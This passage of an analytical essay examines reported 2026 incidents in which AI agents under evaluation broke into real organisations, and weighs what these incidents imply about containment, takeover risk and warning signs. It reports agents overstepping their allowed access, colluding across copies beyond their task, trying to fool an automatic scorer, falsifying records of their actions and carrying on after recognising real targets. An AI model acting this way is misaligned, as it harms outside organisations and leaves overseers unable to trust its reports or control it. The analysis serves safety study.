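On an absolute reading, the attack shows that AI agents had become capable enough to break into a real company without human direction. On a relative reading, it shows what happens when a developer removes safeguards, gives many agents a shared server and sets them tasks they can't complete. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

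OpenAI later tested a model on the same kind of task in different surroundings. When it added the software and standing instructions that its customers' versions use, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This partly favours the relative reading, but the result is preliminary and comes from the company itself. The experiment also measured what the model tends to do, and telling a model to stay within bounds doesn't remove its ability to break in.

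Even the agents' motive is unsettled. Early accounts, including those by The Decoder and Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, described the agents as looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of them wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI still described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The motive affects what to expect next, because an agent gains more by learning to defeat the scoring than by stealing one set of answers.

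The investigators' remit excluded events after 13 July and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read in six days, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They saw no sign that it lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed.

### The breaches at Anthropic and the UK institute

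After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of them, a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. The six runs involved three organisations, and the earliest incident was in April.

Mistaken access explains more here than it does in OpenAI's case. The models had been told that they had no internet connection, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the test environment had left one open. They needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, though some were very persistent, and one scanned about 9,000 targets before it found a way in. Weak defences at the organisations they broke into also helped, and neither of the two that Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

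Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, since the models mostly believed they were attacking a simulation. That view is reasonable for most of the runs, but less so for the four in which Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. When Anthropic published its account on 30 July, nobody outside the company had checked it, because Anthropic was still discussing an independent review with METR.

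The UK's AI Security Institute also had an incident that month. It gives agents open internet access and disables some safety filters to see the most a model can do. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs with seven models. In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 kept up possibly deceptive behaviour towards a real software maintainer, who rejected the code it offered.

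The institute had deliberately given the agents this connection, and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that they had no explicit list of prohibited online actions. The agents were skilled enough to make sustained attempts on real targets, but according to the institute's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and did no known harm. Whether a clear prohibition would have prevented them is unknown.

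The gap between the institute's incident rate, about one run in 12, and Anthropic's, one in 23,500, is weak evidence about the models because the two were measured differently. The institute gave every agent internet access and counted unsuccessful attempts, while Anthropic counted only actual break-ins. The institute's own results are better evidence that the model mattered, since runs of Mythos 5 produced 17 of the 19 actions. But interpreting that share also requires knowing how many runs each model had.

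### What a failed attempt shows

On the absolute conception, a failed attempt is evidence only about the model, so it reassures everyone equally. On the relative conception, it is also evidence about the defences, and how much it reassures depends on where the next attempt takes place.

Suppose an assessor thinks a model is equally likely to be strong or weak, and thinks the same of a company's defences. A strong model beats weak defences 90% of the time, a weak model beats strong defences 5% of the time, and in the other two pairings the attack succeeds 30% of the time. If the model attacks and fails, then by Bayes' rule the chance that the model is strong falls from 50% to 33%, and the chance that the defences are strong rises from 50% to 67%.

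After the failed attack, a second attack of the same kind on the same company has a 23% chance of success, down from 39% before the first. The model's chance against a company that the assessor knows to be weakly defended has fallen less, from 60% to 50%.

The calculation assumes that the attack failed because of the model or the defences. If an accident ended it before either could make a difference, none of the figures should change. The calculation also treats the second attempt as a repeat of the first, although both sides may learn from a failure. In July some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test, because the results would help the other agents. Defenders can learn only from attempts they notice, and Anthropic's report shows how easily organisations can miss one. Known attempts probably over-represent failures, since an attacker that succeeds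 can often hide the evidence.

### "It was contained, so we are safe"

The incidents provide some support for this inference, because ordinary defences worked. Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out on 13 July. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a public software registry removed a model's harmful upload after about an hour, though 15 real systems had run it by then. The maintainer in the UK case refused the code, and CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that the institute contained the incident within about an hour of detecting it.

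The best reply is that defences don't deserve all the credit, so these incidents don't show that society is well defended. In the early hours of 12 July, most of the agents attacking Hugging Face, including the ones coordinating the work, stopped at the same moment, and 80,000 Hours says nobody knows why. OpenAI did not notice until 19 July, when separate activity set off an alarm. The UK institute's containment was quick, but it came after up to three days of activity that the institute had not detected.

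The agents also made little effort to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained falsified records of the agent's actions. These cases were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automatic scorer. Agents that put the same effort into deceiving human investigators would have been harder to catch, so the containment of these agents is weak evidence that such agents could be contained.

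Some people doubt that containment was complete. The Peak quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote that the public evidence is consistent with agents having set up lasting "rogue internal deployments" at OpenAI after 12 July. That is true, but the evidence is also consistent with agents not having done so. OpenAI has since rebuilt the compromised systems and stopped running the research model. Those steps would remove many kinds of hidden foothold, though they can't prove that none survived.

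The record shows only that these defences stopped these agents, which had limited access and were not trying to hide from people. If any of those conditions changes, new evidence is needed that the defences work.

### "It happened, so takeover is near"

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, came close to this opposite conclusion. Platformer quotes her view that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She had in mind a route that starts with agents taking over the AI company. These agents worked in larger numbers, cooperated more, pursued more ambitious goals and were more deceptive than agents in earlier cases of misbehaviour. She argues that another jump of the same size might lead agents to try very hard to keep a hidden operation running inside their developer.

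The best reply is that the agents still lacked a great deal. They were trying to get a passing score on a test, and by 13 July they had not found a general way to do it. They ran on OpenAI's computers, so most of their activity ended when their runs did. They never had to keep control of anything while people who knew about them tried to take it back, which is the main difficulty in a takeover. In Stix and colleagues' terms, the incidents from all three companies and institutes would probably count as "deviations", events that do some harm but are relatively easy to contain. Their scale places two grades of loss of control above deviations.

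Cotra's estimate also has no unit. Her evidence mainly concerns what agents are inclined to do, and a large change in inclination doesn't show how much more skill or access they would need. Someone who accepts that the agents are halfway there could still expect the second half to take two years or twenty.

The incident still matters despite this reply, because it weakened one reason for thinking takeover difficult, the doubt that separate copies of a model would organise themselves without being told to. They did so in July, when more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined it, although they recognised that it was outside their task. An assessor should now take more seriously the possibility that "the AI" in a takeover claim means hundreds of copies.

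### Deception, awareness and capability can arrive in any order

An optimist might expect AI to become dangerous in stages, with years of warning before any model could take over. Weak models would first deceive people clumsily and get caught. Later models would develop situational awareness, an understanding of what they are and whether they are being tested. The ability to take over would come last.

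Whether warning signs appear before takeover capability depends on where the takeover threshold lies. Suppose that, wherever it lies, models begin to deceive at skill 30 and reliably understand their situation at skill 50. If takeover requires skill 100, both signs come first. If people give AI systems so much access that the threshold falls to 20, takeover capability comes before either sign, and an observer who is waiting for deception will see nothing wrong. If strong defences and tight permissions raise the threshold to 300, models could be deceptive and aware of their situation for a long time without being able to take over.

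Most routes to takeover require deception and awareness, at least against people who resist, so the capability can't come before them. The exception is a system that already runs so much that it hardly needs to hide. Such a system might not attempt a takeover while it misunderstood its position, but a later update could supply the missing understanding. Because the system would already have the access it needed, people would then have very little time between the last warning sign and the attempt.

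The 2026 incidents already show these traits at uneven levels, since the models could do real damage while they were wrong about basic facts of their situation. OpenAI's agents worked hard to deceive a check on their methods that they had read about in a research paper but that OpenAI had never switched on. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 correctly concluded it was on the open internet, then talked itself out of that conclusion and attacked real systems. One of its arguments was that a computer showing a date in 2026 had to be part of a staged environment.

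Greater awareness isn't always a bad sign, either. The newest of Anthropic's three models was the only one that stopped once it realised its target was real. Each incident involved only one model and the tasks differed, so this is barely a pattern, as Anthropic acknowledges. Still, an observer who sees awareness increase should also check how the model acts on it.

### The point of no return

All of this assumes that a warning leaves time to act. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover*, argued that the date that matters is the one on which people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He calls this the point of no return, and he thinks it could come years before any AI is in charge. He gives three examples:

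- A superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon build and release their own, and there isn't enough time to persuade them not to.
- Fairly weak AIs have spread through the economy. Their abilities are improving faster than safety methods, and so much money depends on them that political opposition blocks any slowdown.
- AI is good at little except persuasion, but persuasion tools have made public debate so partisan that governments and AI projects can't take the risk seriously.

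Neither conception's main warning signs would be enough in these cases. Tests of the confined superhuman AI could give a clear result and still come too late. No test of a single model would reveal the problem with the weak AIs in the economy, though a survey of dependence on them might. The persuasion example is the most difficult, because the people who should respond to the signs can no longer agree on what they mean.

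A warning sign is useful only if it appears early enough for a response to be completed before the point of no return. Suppose a takeover would come in 2040, the point of no return is 2034, and an effective response needs three years. A sign that appears in 2033 is then two years too late, even though the takeover is still seven years away. OpenAI's July incident had the same structure on a smaller scale. After the alarm of 27 June, there were two weeks in which stopping the tests would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did act on the alarm of 19 July, but Hugging Face had ended the attack six days earlier.

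Kokotajlo accepts that influence over the future may decline over several years rather than disappear on a single day. In that case, a warning sign gradually becomes less useful the later it appears. A late sign is also worth acting on whenever nobody is sure that the point of no return has passed. If there is a 70% chance that it has, a response still has a 30% chance of coming in time.

The most convincing warning signs tend to appear last. An AI that has seized a power grid leaves little doubt, but a few odd notes on a server could mean almost anything, and people will soon stop listening to an observer who raises the alarm over every such note. Stix and colleagues worry about both reacting too late and raising false alarms, and think the lack of an agreed definition of loss of control makes each more likely.

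Investigating small incidents better would make early signs more informative. The Decoder reported that after the July attack, METR proposed that AI companies systematically log their agents' misbehaviour and examine what drove the most serious cases, ideally with independent researchers. An investigator at OpenAI would have had a handful of short notes to read in May, but more than 70,000 messages and files by the middle of July.
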